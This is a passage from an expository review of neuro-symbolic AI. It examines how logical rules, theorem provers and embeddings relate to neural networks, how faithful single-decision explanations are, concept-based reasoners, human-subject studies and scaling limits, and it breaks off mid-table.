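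Probabilistic reasoning can also be expressed as tensor operations. *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues, 2026) represents logical formulas as tensors of zeros and ones and probability distributions as tensors of non-negative numbers. Logical, probabilistic and neural inference can then all be done by contraction, which multiplies tensors and sums over the indices they share. The paper adds that contraction is computationally hard in general, so the shared notation does not remove the difficulty of hard inference problems.

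### Turning a network into formulas

Results in the opposite direction, from networks to logic, are much older than Tensor Logic. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of on-off neurons with logical expressions. In 1951 Robert McNaughton proved a similar result for Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic in which "if A then B" has the truth value min(1 − a + b, 1), where a and b are the truth values of A and B. He showed that the functions it can express are exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions with integer coefficients whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. This connects the logic to networks whose units add up their inputs and cut the sum off at 0 and 1.

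In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) extend these results to networks with the widely used ReLU units, which replace a negative sum with 0 and leave a positive one unchanged. They use Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic plus a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. They prove that every formula of this logic has an equivalent ReLU network and that, after rescaling, every ReLU network whose weights are fractions has an equivalent formula.

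Going from logic to networks is simple. "If A then B" takes two units:

`m = ReLU(a − b)`
`output = ReLU(1 − m)`

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, m is 0.5 and the output is 0.5, which is the Łukasiewicz value.

Translating a network into a formula takes more work because activations can be any size, while truth values must lie between 0 and 1. Heiman and colleagues choose a number k large enough for the inputs in question and turn each activation x into (k + x)/(2k). If k is 10, an activation of 3 becomes 0.65 and one of −3 becomes 0.35. An activation of 0 becomes 0.5, so a truth value of 0.5 in such a formula means only that a unit is inactive.

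Weights are a further difficulty because the logic can add but has no general multiplication. The proof multiplies the whole expression by a number that cancels the fractions, then replaces each multiplication with repeated addition. In one example, 5/7 × (x + 3/7) is multiplied by 49 to give 5 × (7x + 3), which contains x 35 times when written as repeated addition.

The formulas also grow with depth, because each unit's formula contains the formulas of all the units that feed into it. If every unit has 100 inputs, the formula for a unit in the third layer contains a million occurrences of the original inputs, even if no weight needs more than one copy. Abbreviating each repeated part with a name such as g1 or g2 shortens the formula, but the reader then has one line for every unit, which amounts to a list of the network's units.

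Translating a car's stopping network in this way would yield a formula that connects the brightness of individual pixels to "stop". Nothing in the formula would be called red_light, and the proof gives no method for finding the part that tracks red lights, if there is one. Logical Neural Networks avoid this problem because their designers start from named formulas and give each part its own neuron. Heiman and colleagues mention verification as a use for logical translations. A long formula without names might be enough for that, since a program would read it. They call it "debatable" whether people find fuzzy logic easy to process.

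### Matching symbols by distance

In the aunt program, Ann and Dora are separate rows and have nothing in common beyond the facts about them. One can write each person as a vector with a single 1 in that person's own position, as d'Avila Garcez and colleagues describe in their survey. The vectors for any two people are then equally far apart. Embeddings can instead place some symbols closer together than others, and training can change these positions.

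Neural theorem provers, which Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, introduced, use embeddings inside a Prolog-style search. Prolog starts from a query and looks for a fact or the conclusion of a rule that matches it, then does the same for each condition of the rule. Two names match only if they are identical. In a neural theorem prover, two predicates or two constants match to the degree

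`exp(−distance between their embeddings)`

which is 1 for identical symbols and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Variables work as in Prolog. A proof scores as its weakest match, and a query scores as its best proof.

Suppose the database contains these two facts and one rule:

`dad(abe, homer).`
`parent(homer, bart).`
`grandfather(x, y) :- father(x, z), parent(z, y).`

The query is grandpa(abe, bart). Prolog finds no match and fails. The neural theorem prover, given suitable embeddings, can proceed as follows:

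| Step | Symbols compared | Distance | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and conclusion of the rule | grandpa, grandfather | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| First condition and first fact | father, dad | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| Second condition and second fact | parent, parent | 0 | 1 |

The proof scores 0.74, and this score depends only on the weakest match, which is between father and dad. If the query is a known fact, training raises the score by moving the embeddings of father and dad closer together, and leaves the other embeddings unchanged. Training also uses altered facts, such as grandpa(bart, abe), and lowers their scores. Rocktäschel and Riedel hide each known fact while the prover tries to prove it, so that the fact can't be used as its own proof.

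The spelling of a predicate's name does not affect how a differentiable prover matches it. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, a 2020 paper that develops the method, gives the example of grandPa and g, two predicates that such a prover can match because they mean the same thing. Embeddings can therefore recover the fact that two predicates with unrelated names play the same role in the data, which the renaming test removes.

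Because the exponential is never 0, any two facts with the same number of arguments match to some degree, and some of the resulting proofs are absurd. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) works through the query child(bob, an) for a database that records mother(an, bob). One of the two derivations it lists reaches the correct conclusion by matching child with mother and Bob with An. Soft matching also increases the amount of computation. In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) report that considering every possible proof quickly becomes infeasible even for small databases, and that keeping only the highest-scoring proofs gives an accurate approximation.

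### How a prover's rules get their names

A neural theorem prover can also learn rules. The designer supplies a template such as

`r(x, y) :- s(x, z), t(z, y).`

where r, s and t are new predicates with random embeddings. Training moves them along with everything else. Afterwards each one takes the name of the nearest known predicate, and the rule gets a confidence equal to the weakest of these matches.

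For example, suppose r lies 0.2 from uncle, s lies 0.1 from brother, and t lies 0.6 from parent and 0.65 from aunt. The match scores are 0.82 for uncle, 0.90 for brother, 0.55 for parent and 0.52 for aunt. The rule is printed as "a parent's brother is an uncle", with a confidence of 0.55. The printed version omits that the rule applies almost as strongly to an aunt's brother.

Rocktäschel and Riedel describe a learned rule's confidence as an upper bound on the score of any proof that uses the rule, so it measures how well the names fit the vectors, not how often the rule is true. On a database of 244 countries, their system learned that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour, with a confidence of 0.63. They point out that this rule does not always hold.

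The names also need to mean something to the reader. On a database of kinship terms, the system learned this rule with a confidence of 0.98:

`term15(x, y) :- term5(y, x).`

Because the predicates in that database are anonymous, readers can learn from the rule that one kinship term is the inverse of another, but not which relatives the terms refer to.

On the countries data, the system recovered the rules needed for all three tasks when the prover was trained jointly with ComplEx, a model that scores each fact directly from embeddings and uses no rules. The prover did poorly alone. On the kinship data, it ranked the right answer first in 48% of queries, compared with 70% for ComplEx alone and 76% for the two together.

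### Planted rules that the prover should find

Nobody knows the true rules for most databases, so researchers usually judge a rule learner by its predictions. In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, de Jong and Sha (2019) generated artificial data with five predicates and one planted rule that always held. They gave the basic prover the correct template and three chances to fill it, and repeated each test 50 times. The table shows how often at least one learned rule was the planted one. The fact score is the chance that a true fact outranks a false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

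| Planted rule | Rule found | Fact score | Rule found after their change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition, on one object | 48% | 0.91 | 100% |
| One condition, on a pair | 58% | 0.98 | 97% |
| Two conditions, on one object | 4% | 0.81 | 92% |
| Two conditions, on a pair | 2% | 0.89 | 92% |
| Three conditions, on one object | 2% | 0.81 | 38% |

When the rule had two or three conditions, the prover almost never found it, yet it still predicted facts far better than chance. Someone who saw only the predictions would have had no reason to distrust the printed rules.

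De Jong and Sha trace the failure to a competition between proofs. Suppose the planted rule is that anyone who has a brother has a sibling, and the data record that Emily has both. The prover can show that she has a sibling by using a learned rule, or by matching "has a brother" directly with "has a sibling". Training updates only the proof that scores higher, which raises its score further. If the direct match starts with the higher score, the rule's embeddings never move. Across runs, the final scores of the rule and the direct match had a correlation of −0.85. Moving the most promising rule's embeddings halfway to the right predicates before training raised its success from 0% to 90% when the rule had two conditions on one object.

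The direct match also distorts what the given predicates contribute to inference. Distance is the same in both directions, so if "has a brother" proves "has a sibling" with a score of 0.9, then "has a sibling" also proves "has a brother" with a score of 0.9. The planted rule holds only from brother to sibling. Training on false examples penalizes the reverse inference, for instance when Alex has only a sister and the prover concludes that Alex has a brother, but a single distance can't be both small enough to allow one inference and large enough to block the other. The predicate still refers to brothers in the database, and the recorded facts about them are still correct, but training has changed what follows from the predicate. A learned predicate such as red_light usually has the opposite problem, in that its role in inference stays fixed while what it refers to changes.

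The remedy was to update the two best proofs of each general kind together, which raised success to 92% for rules with two conditions. Updating the three best raised success to 64% for rules with three conditions. With two planted rules instead of one, the improved prover still found only 47% of the two-condition rules, and its success fell to 34% when a single planted rule held 70% of the time.

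In *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, Maene and De Raedt (2023) list properties that soft matching should have, including non-redundant proofs, well-defined proof scores and non-sparse gradients, and find that the Neural Theorem Prover lacks them. Their replacement, DeepSoftLog, treats matches as probabilities instead of fuzzy truth values. They report that it can outperform the best existing systems on neural-symbolic benchmarks.

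### Facts stored as sums of vectors

Tensor Logic also uses embeddings, but it adds up evidence, whereas a neural theorem prover takes the best proof. Domingos starts with random vectors of length 1. In a space with many dimensions, two such vectors are nearly at right angles, so their dot product, the sum of the products of their entries, is close to 0. The dot product of a vector with itself is 1.

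A set can then be stored as the sum of its members' vectors. The dot product of Ann's vector with this sum is about 1 if she is in the set and about 0 if not, with a typical error of √(N/D) for N members and D dimensions. For 100 members and 400 dimensions, the error is 0.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 would often give the wrong answer. With 10,000 dimensions, the error is 0.1 and mistakes are very rare.

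Relations work the same way. Each fact contributes the product of its two vectors, and the score for a new pair A and B is

`sum, over all recorded facts (x, y), of similarity(x, A) × similarity(y, B)`

where similarity is the dot product. Rules multiply these stored relations just as the aunt rule multiplies matrices. Errors can build up over several steps, so Domingos suggests converting the results back to zeros and ones from time to time and storing them afresh.

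Training can replace the random vectors with learned ones, and conclusions about one object then extend to similar objects. Suppose the database records parent(ann, bob), and Ella's embedding has a similarity of 0.8 to Ann's. The score for parent(ella, bob) is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. This kind of analogy might be useful for a relation such as "lives in the same climate as", but it is a mistake for parenthood.

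### Temperature and strict deduction

To control the borrowing, Domingos passes each result through a sigmoid with a temperature T:

`1 / (1 + exp(−score/T))`

A high temperature is meant to allow loose analogies and a low one to suppress them. Different rules can have different temperatures, with 0 for mathematical truths. According to Domingos, a temperature of 0 effectively makes every object similar only to itself, so reasoning becomes "purely deductive". He contrasts this with language models, which can hallucinate even at a temperature of 0.

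The formula as written does not do this. Lowering T makes the curve steeper around a score of 0, so every positive score moves towards 1, including the borrowed ones. The last column adds a threshold by subtracting 0.9 from the score first.

| Score | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T close to 0 | T close to 0, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (recorded fact) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 (borrowed from Ann) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
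| 0 (no connection) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without the threshold, lowering the temperature turns the doubtful conclusion that Ella is a parent into a certain one. Domingos uses a threshold of one half for random vectors, but Ella's 0.8 would pass that too. The threshold must be higher than the greatest similarity between any two different objects.

Even that may not be enough, because scores add up. Suppose Ann and Dee are both recorded as Bob's parents, and Ella has a similarity of 0.5 to each. Her score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as for a recorded fact, so no threshold on the total can separate the two. Applying the threshold to each similarity before adding would work, because every object would then match only itself. But the system would then compute exactly what the matrices of zeros and ones compute, and deduction would be strict only because the learned embeddings no longer affected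 the answer.

Shah and Zadrozny describe their implementation as the first empirical validation of the framework. Besides the Bible genealogy, which used no embeddings, they report two experiments with learned embeddings. In one, they trained a small model on 245 facts matching capitals to countries and 245 matching countries to regions. They then asked which region a capital is in, a question that requires both relations and never appeared in training. Their table lists correct answers for all seven cities shown, from Tokyo to King Edward Point. This is encouraging, but the same data could have supplied more than 200 test cases.

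The other experiment used FB15k-237, a knowledge graph with 14,541 entities and 237 relations. Shah and Zadrozny built each relation from its facts, as Domingos proposes, and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The system scored 0.307 on ordinary missing facts, compared with about 0.29 for TransE, a simple older model, and 0.478 for the best recent method they cite.

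They also collected 1,000 test cases in which two recorded facts lead from one entity to another and a third fact connects the pair directly. They removed the direct facts before training and tested whether the system could find the second entity by following the two steps. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.335. The system ranked the right entity first in 24% of cases and in the top ten in 52%.

These figures are far from the exact results on the genealogy, but 24% is not an error rate for deduction, because two steps from the same starting point can lead to many entities, and an exact program would return all of them without putting the desired one first. A ranking also can't show how many of the entities near the top are false conclusions. At most 256 vectors can be at right angles to each other in the 256-dimensional embedding space, so many of the 14,541 entities must have some similarity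 to others.

This experiment uses a temperature of 0.1, but only as a scaling factor during training. Shah and Zadrozny report no run at zero temperature and no comparison between temperatures, so their work does not test the claim about strict deduction. A good test would be to store the genealogy's 1,727 parent links as learned embeddings, derive the ancestors at several temperatures, and count how many of the 33,945 correct links are missing and how many false ones appear.

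## What an explanation of a single decision can show

People usually want an explanation of one decision, such as why the car stopped at a particular corner. Suppose a DeepProbLog-style car assigns probability p = 0.1 to a pedestrian and r = 0.9 to a red light. With the two stop rules, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91, so the car stops. Because the predicates and rules are explicit, there are at least five ways to explain this stop.

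### Five explanations of one stop

| Explanation | Question it answers | Answer for this stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of rules and facts | How does the conclusion follow? | There is a red light (0.9), and a red light is a reason to stop |
| Most probable set of facts | Which situation most likely lies behind the answer? | A red light and no pedestrian (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) |
| Effect of correcting one predicate | What would the answer be if this output changed? | P(stop) is 0.1 without the red light and 0.9 without the pedestrian |
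| Smallest change | What is the least that would have made the car go? | A red-light output below 0.44 |
| Degree to which a rule holds | How well does this decision comply with the rule? | "If there is a red light, stop" has a truth value of 0.92 |

A reader can see the premises in the chain and check each step. A second chain leads to "stop" through the pedestrian, but its probability is only 0.1.

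The most probable set of facts assigns a value to every predicate, including those that the chain doesn't need. Here it adds that there is no pedestrian. This set accounts for 0.81 of the 0.91 probability of stopping, or 89%. With more predicates, even the most probable set can be unlikely. If a scene has 20 independent predicates and the network assigns a probability of 90% to the more likely value of each, the most probable set has a probability of 12%.

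To find the effect of a correction, a person changes one output and the system recomputes the answer. The search for the smallest change starts instead from a different answer and looks for what would produce it. If the car goes whenever P(stop) is below one half, lowering the red-light output from 0.9 to just under 0.44 is enough. Lowering the pedestrian output can't make the car go, because P(stop) is still 0.9 when p is 0. The car should therefore stop even if there is certainly no pedestrian, which is another kind of explanation. *Π-NeSy* (2025) describes a system that derives such "even if" statements and justifications that list premises sufficient for the result. The system uses degrees of possibility instead of probabilities.

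The degree to which a rule holds is a poor guide to the reason for a decision. If "stop" has a truth value of 0.91, the Reichenbach formula gives 0.92 for "if there is a red light, stop" and 0.99 for "if there is a pedestrian, stop". The pedestrian rule scores higher because its condition is almost false, even though the pedestrian output contributed little to the stop. For a network that learned from a penalty and runs without its rules, this degree is the only one of the five that still applies.

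### When the car reports a pedestrian as a red light

Now suppose the light at this corner was green, a pedestrian was crossing, and the network had learned to swap the two predicates. It would still give p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, and all five explanations would be the same as before, since they depend only on these two numbers and the rules. The car would be right to stop and every step of the chain would be valid, but the car would have stopped because of the pedestrian, not a red light.

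Marra and colleagues noted that such an explanation is faithful only to the symbolic computation. They consider neural-symbolic models interpretable by design when the reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the network as in the rules. The swapped network does not meet the second condition.

The most probable set of facts is now wrong about both predicates. The smallest change suggests that the car would have gone if the light had been green, but it already was. If the swap is complete, removing the pedestrian would have made the car go.

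A correction can be dangerous even when it is true. Someone who sees no red light in the image might set r to 0, but P(stop) then falls to 0.1 and the car drives towards the pedestrian. The person also has to set p to 1, although the pedestrian doesn't appear in the chain that explained the stop. Anyone who corrects a trace should therefore also check the predicates it leaves out.

The false explanation can still help to locate the fault. An engineer who compares it with the image will see that the system reported a red light where there isn't one. If the rules are correct and the program applies them correctly, the fault must be in the network that supplies the predicates. An ordinary network that outputs only "stop" would have given the right answer here, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

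Someone can check the explanation of a single decision only if they can see the scene. An accident investigator with only the log entry "red light, 0.9" can't tell a network with swapped predicates from a sound one. A thousand such entries wouldn't help, because the swapped network produces valid chains and correct stops every time. The explanation alone therefore can't show that the stated reason was the real one, which requires testing the predicates against labelled images.

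An explanation can also extend into the network. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) proposes working backwards from the decision, through the symbolic part, to the neural part. For the stop, the symbolic part needs only red_light, so the next step is to find which parts of the image are enough to make the network output red_light. If those parts lie on a person's coat, a single image reveals the fault. The paper argues that dividing the work between the neural and symbolic parts makes this easier than explaining a purely neural system, because the network has a smaller and more focused task. Marra and colleagues also suggest tracing the circuits inside the network, or training a more readable model to replace it.

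Once engineers have found a faulty predicate, they can correct its value for one decision or retrain the network so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. Named predicates make retraining more precise. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes work in which Stammer and colleagues showed that explanations in terms of the raw input are sometimes not enough to stop a network from reaching right answers through irrelevant cues. A heat map may highlight the right object without showing whether the network used its shape or its colour. Their system solved this problem by letting users give feedback as logical statements about the objects.

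### A new rule for every input

The stop example uses the same rule for every scene. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which uses neural networks to write a separate rule for each input and then executes that rule.

DCR starts with a truth value and an embedding for each concept, the paper's word for predicates such as "yellow" or "round". For each possible answer, two small networks read every embedding. One determines whether the concept appears in the rule as it is or with a "not", and the other whether it appears at all. DCR joins the selected concepts with "and". For a picture of a banana, the result might be

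`banana ⇔ not round and yellow`

which leaves out "soft" because bananas can be soft or hard. DCR then evaluates the rule using only the truth values. If "round" is 0.1 and "yellow" is 0.8, "not round" is 0.9. The "and" takes the minimum, so the truth value of "banana" is 0.8. During training, the choices of "not" and of which concepts to include are themselves numbers between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust the networks that make them.

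In the digit addition task, DCR had to learn the rules as well as the digits, with only the sums as labels. It reached 97.4% accuracy, while four systems that started with the rules of addition, including DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, reached between 97.2% and 98.0%. One learned rule was that the sum is 17 if the first digit is 9 and the second is 8, or the reverse. Barbiero and colleagues list learned rules from three tasks with known answers. For these rules, rounding every number to true or false changed the predicted label in at most 0.02% of cases.

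DCR also searches for small changes that would alter an answer. It inverts the concepts in the rule one at a time, from most to least relevant, until the prediction changes. In the experiments, the model's confidence usually fell quickly after a few inversions. The rules also changed little when Barbiero and colleagues slightly altered the input. Explanations from LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one prediction, were much less stable.

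### What the written rule leaves out

The executed rule fully determines DCR's answer, but neural networks choose the rule. Suppose two scenes have the same truth values: there is a red light and no pedestrian. The networks could produce "stop if there is a red light" for one scene and "stop if there is no red light" for the other. DCR would execute both rules correctly and reach opposite decisions. A reader could see which rule applied to each scene, but not why the networks chose different rules. In principle, the networks could make the whole decision by choosing whether to negate a condition in the rule.

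The results suggest that the choice of rule carries information that the concepts' truth values lack. DCR outperformed other interpretable models by up to about 25% in ROC AUC, which measures how often a positive case scores higher than a negative one. Its advantage was largest on tasks where the embeddings contained more information than the truth values. DCR evaluates its rules on truth values alone, so the extra information can only have entered through the choice of rule, which is the part people can't read.

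Some of DCR's mistakes show the same thing. In a task called Trigonometry, the correct rules assign class 1 when three concepts are all true and class 0 when all three are false. For several inputs, the system got some of the concepts wrong, producing a mixture such as false, true, true. Neither correct rule applies to that mixture, so a fixed program would have exposed the problem. DCR instead generated the rule "class 1 if not the first concept, and the second, and the third", which matched the mistaken values and gave the wrong class. Barbiero and colleagues present these cases as evidence that the rules explain errors. The rules do so for someone who knows the correct ones, but to anyone else the new rule looks as reasonable as any other.

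Barbiero and colleagues describe DCR's overall behaviour by collecting the rules it produced for the training inputs, rounding them and joining them with "or". They acknowledge that the result may not match the model's exact reasoning. New inputs can also produce rules that are not in the collection.

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) limits this freedom. Its network selects a rule from a learned set, which people can inspect and software can verify. If every rule for "go" contains "not pedestrian", the car can't go while the pedestrian predicate is true, whichever rule the network selects. People still can't see why the network selects a particular rule, and the guarantee doesn't cover pedestrians that the predicate misses.

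### Querying a model and retraining it

A user can also start from an explanation to change a model. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez propose a loop of logical queries and retraining in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*. A query can cover one picture or a whole collection. The system saves the new weights after each round, and the user can repeat the cycle until the answers are satisfactory.

In the quagga experiment, a query about a single picture led to the general rule that a striped member of the horse family must be black and white to count as a zebra. The rule required two more probes, one for black-and-white objects and one for colourful ones.

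Correcting a network in this way requires retraining it, whereas in DeepProbLog a new value for red_light immediately changes the decision. The probes only read the network, so setting "striped" to 0 would not affect the classification. Retraining can also change the network's answers for other pictures. An ordinary zebra photographed in orange evening light might not register as black and white, and the new rule would then push the network to reject it. The user can't tell from the quagga's scores whether this happened, so they would also need to test the retrained network on other zebras.

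Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also applied the method to fairness, using data on income, credit risk and repeat offending. They used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, to look for unequal treatment of men and women. They then added rules requiring equal outcomes for men and women in the same risk class. Retraining with these rules improved the fairness measures, and the models remained about as accurate. But when the system evaluates such a rule by averaging over people, it requires equal outcomes only on average. A woman who is refused a loan therefore can't conclude from the rule's high score that a man with the same record would also have been refused.

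### How often researchers test explanations

In *Symbols and Neurons* (July 2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano review 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extract symbols from a trained network, 71 add symbolic knowledge during training, and 123 combine symbolic and neural components in one system. They say that evaluation methods vary and that studies with human subjects are "scarce". They recommend that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy, and that systems for high-stakes use be tested with users or auditors. They list errors in turning perception into symbols among the common failures of systems that produce reasoning traces.

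In a smaller review, *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024) examined 54 papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which aimed at interpretability. They cite five with user studies, which suggests a share of roughly 9%. They don't count tests of faithfulness, but write that researchers don't often assess whether explanations match the actual decision process. A reader usually has to understand the method in depth to judge whether they do.

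*Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey of 191 studies, cautions against assuming that a system is explainable because its logic is readable. It suggests that non-experts may need the system's explanation translated into simpler terms.

### Experiments with people

In one of the five user studies, from *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), three native English speakers read explanations of text classifications and guessed the class from the explanation alone. Each person judged 1,000 logical rules and 500 explanations from a method based on linear regression. Their guesses matched the model's classification more often when they read rules. The rules therefore made the classification easier to guess, but a rule could do that without being the basis for the model's classification.

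*Bridging the Gap* (2020) tested explanations of why an agent's plan was better than an alternative a user had suggested. An explanation might state that an action in the alternative lacks a necessary condition. The 20 participants gave these explanations an average completeness rating of 3.2 out of 5. The paper concludes that the missing condition seems to be useful information but may not be a complete explanation.

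Larger experiments with concept bottleneck models have measured whether explanations improve people's decisions. In these models, a network predicts named concepts and a second, simpler part computes the answer from them. Users can inspect and correct the concepts much as they would in DeepProbLog, although the second part isn't a logical rule.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people on two tasks. One group decided whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items and received no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without help, with the model's answer only, with the answer and six concepts, or with concepts they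 could also change. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

In the email task, people working alone were 76% accurate. Accuracy rose to 81% with the model's answer and to 83% with the concepts, whether or not people could change them. The differences among the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. On emails the model got wrong, however, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This is some evidence that visible concepts help people notice errors, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

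Across the two tasks, Bogani and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models helped people more than the answer alone only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and changed them. The last condition is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to change the concepts, and those who did may already have been more careful. The researchers also found signs that incorrect concepts reduce trust in the model.

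Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results earlier, in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions, with help from a model that was right on 70% of the images. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some players had a model with a built-in fault. It had been trained on cards with differently designed aces and sevens, so it was less accurate on standard cards.

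People made 65% of their Blackjack corrections on the faulty model, which suggests that the visible concepts drew attention to its mistakes. But only 23 of the 52 players who could change the concepts did so, as did 7 of the 12 dermatology participants. Most changes had no effect on the model's answer. In dermatology, 14 of 93 altered the diagnosis, and in Blackjack, 29 of 243 altered the suggested move. Participants' choices agreed more with the model when they could see and change its concepts, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts often increased trust in the model and that this trust was sometimes misplaced.

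Transparency can make errors harder to notice. Stan and colleagues cite experiments with 3,800 participants, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people who saw how a model worked were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes. The apparent reasons were too much information and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. An inspector checking 21 predicates for every street scene could overlook a false one for the same reasons.

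## Comparison with ordinary neural networks at scale

Checking 21 predicates for every street scene is already hard work, and those predicates cover only a few driving decisions. A system that knew as much about the world as a person does would need far more. Ordinary neural networks have also become easier to interpret. Either the larger number of predicates or this progress could reduce the advantage of explicit rules.

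### The argument from size

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system can get a fact such as "tyres are usually black" only if people write it in or a learning algorithm finds it. People can't write down every such fact, because there are too many and nearly all have exceptions, such as muddy tyres. Byrnes cites Cyc, a long-running attempt to enter common sense by hand, as a warning.

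If an algorithm finds the facts, people may understand the algorithm, as they did with the language model GPT-3, but the result will be a huge collection of unnamed nodes. A connection from node 484,280,985 to node 687,664,334 with a weight of 0.034 is as opaque in a probabilistic diagram as in a neural network. Making the model much smaller isn't realistic either. A model with 175,000 numbers, a millionth of what GPT-3 has, would have fewer than nine for each of the roughly 20,000 words an average adult knows.

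1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that the difficulty of interpreting large neural networks comes from their subject matter and has little to do with matrices. Image networks form detectors for lines, eyes and faces because images contain these things. Text can be about anything that exists or might exist. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any model matching GPT-4 at predicting human text would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever it was built from. Matrices are easier to interpret when the task is small, and researchers have worked out how some small networks compute their answers.

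Nobody has built a rule-based model that predicts text that well, so the prediction is untested. It also has little bearing on narrower tasks. Few people would read all 33,945 ancestor links in Shah and Zadrozny's Bible genealogy, but anyone can check one of them without reading the rest. A large system is impossible to read in full, but a single part can stay readable if its meaning depends on few other parts.

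Byrnes accepts that a probabilistic model might do the same job with fewer nodes than a deep network, and that the deep network would be even harder to read. But he expects the probabilistic model to still have millions, billions or trillions of nodes. His critics mostly compare the two kinds of system, whereas he doubts that people could read either one.

One critic, who works on probabilistic programming, replied that a learned model can stay readable if people design its building blocks. Some systems describe a series of measurements by combining components such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. Training picks the combination, but each component keeps its definition, so people can understand "a trend plus a yearly cycle" without further tests. Byrnes accepts this for small problems but doubts that a model would stay readable if it were a billion times more complicated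 and had to cover both etiquette and advanced mathematics.

The same critic pointed to large symbolic models that people already maintain, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software and a simulator of epidemics. Perhaps no one understands the whole of any of these models, but people can work on one part at a time. These examples show that size alone doesn't make a symbolic model unreadable. However, people wrote those parts for purposes they could state, and the critic conceded that automatic methods for writing such programs are still at an early stage. Wentworth's warning that labels can mislead also applies to handwritten programs.

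Another reply comes from computer security, where engineers restrict how they build a program instead of trying to prove an arbitrary one safe afterwards. It can be impossible to determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, but every plain Datalog program does, because it can derive only a limited number of facts from a finite database. A designer who keeps the rule linking red_light to stop fixed can similarly guarantee what follows from red_light. But no restriction on the rules can ensure that the network's red_light output corresponds to actual red lights.

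### What exact inference costs

Large rule systems can also be too slow to run. DeepProbLog sums over all the situations in which the car must stop, a calculation called weighted model counting. Marra and colleagues note that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Twenty-one yes-or-no predicates give about two million possible situations, and 100 give about 10³⁰.

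The structure of a rule often makes it unnecessary to check every combination of possible values. If any one of 100 independent conditions is enough to stop a car, the probability of stopping is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each condition is false. Similarly, two handwritten 15-digit numbers have 10³⁰ possible readings, but a program can add them column by column. Each column has at most 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so there are at most 3,000 to check.

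DeepProbLog's compiled circuits exploit such savings. For suitable circuits, many kinds of inference take time proportional to the circuit's size, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Graphics processors can evaluate a circuit faster without reducing its size.

Designers who can't afford exact inference have to approximate, and what they can still guarantee depends on the method:

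- **Certified bounds.** A variant of DPNL ends its search early. In the earlier example, the case with a red light alone put the probability of "stop" between 0.9 and 1, which settles the decision if the car stops at anything above one half.
- **Sampling.** A program can draw situations at random and count how many require a stop. If a dangerous combination has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 draws will miss it about 90% of the time.
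- **Imitation.** A method called A-NeSI trains neural networks to approximate the results of symbolic inference. Later queries are fast, but the rule's text now describes what these networks were trained to imitate, which may differ from what they compute.
- **Local training.** Some systems replace the full sum with many small calculations during training and use an exact solver for the final prediction. In protein design, this made it possible to train on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

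Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that neural-symbolic systems can't scale. They suggest that training can often use rough approximations, while certifying a decision may need much more computation. An ordinary feed-forward network avoids this scaling problem because it does the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given size, but its answer isn't guaranteed to follow from a rule.

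### Rules that are easier to learn can be harder to read

Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, trained controllers for heating and cooling simulated buildings. They summarise one of their lessons as "the more learnable, the less interpretable". A simplified version of one of their rules shows why. Suppose the thermostat should be at 30 °C, which in effect turns the cooling off, when the price of electricity is above 1.5, and at 20 °C otherwise. To train the threshold, one can replace the sharp choice with a mixture:

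`setting = 20 + 10 × σ(γ × (price − 1.5))`

Here σ is the S-shaped curve and γ determines how steep it is.

| Price | Sharp rule | γ = 20 | γ = 1 |
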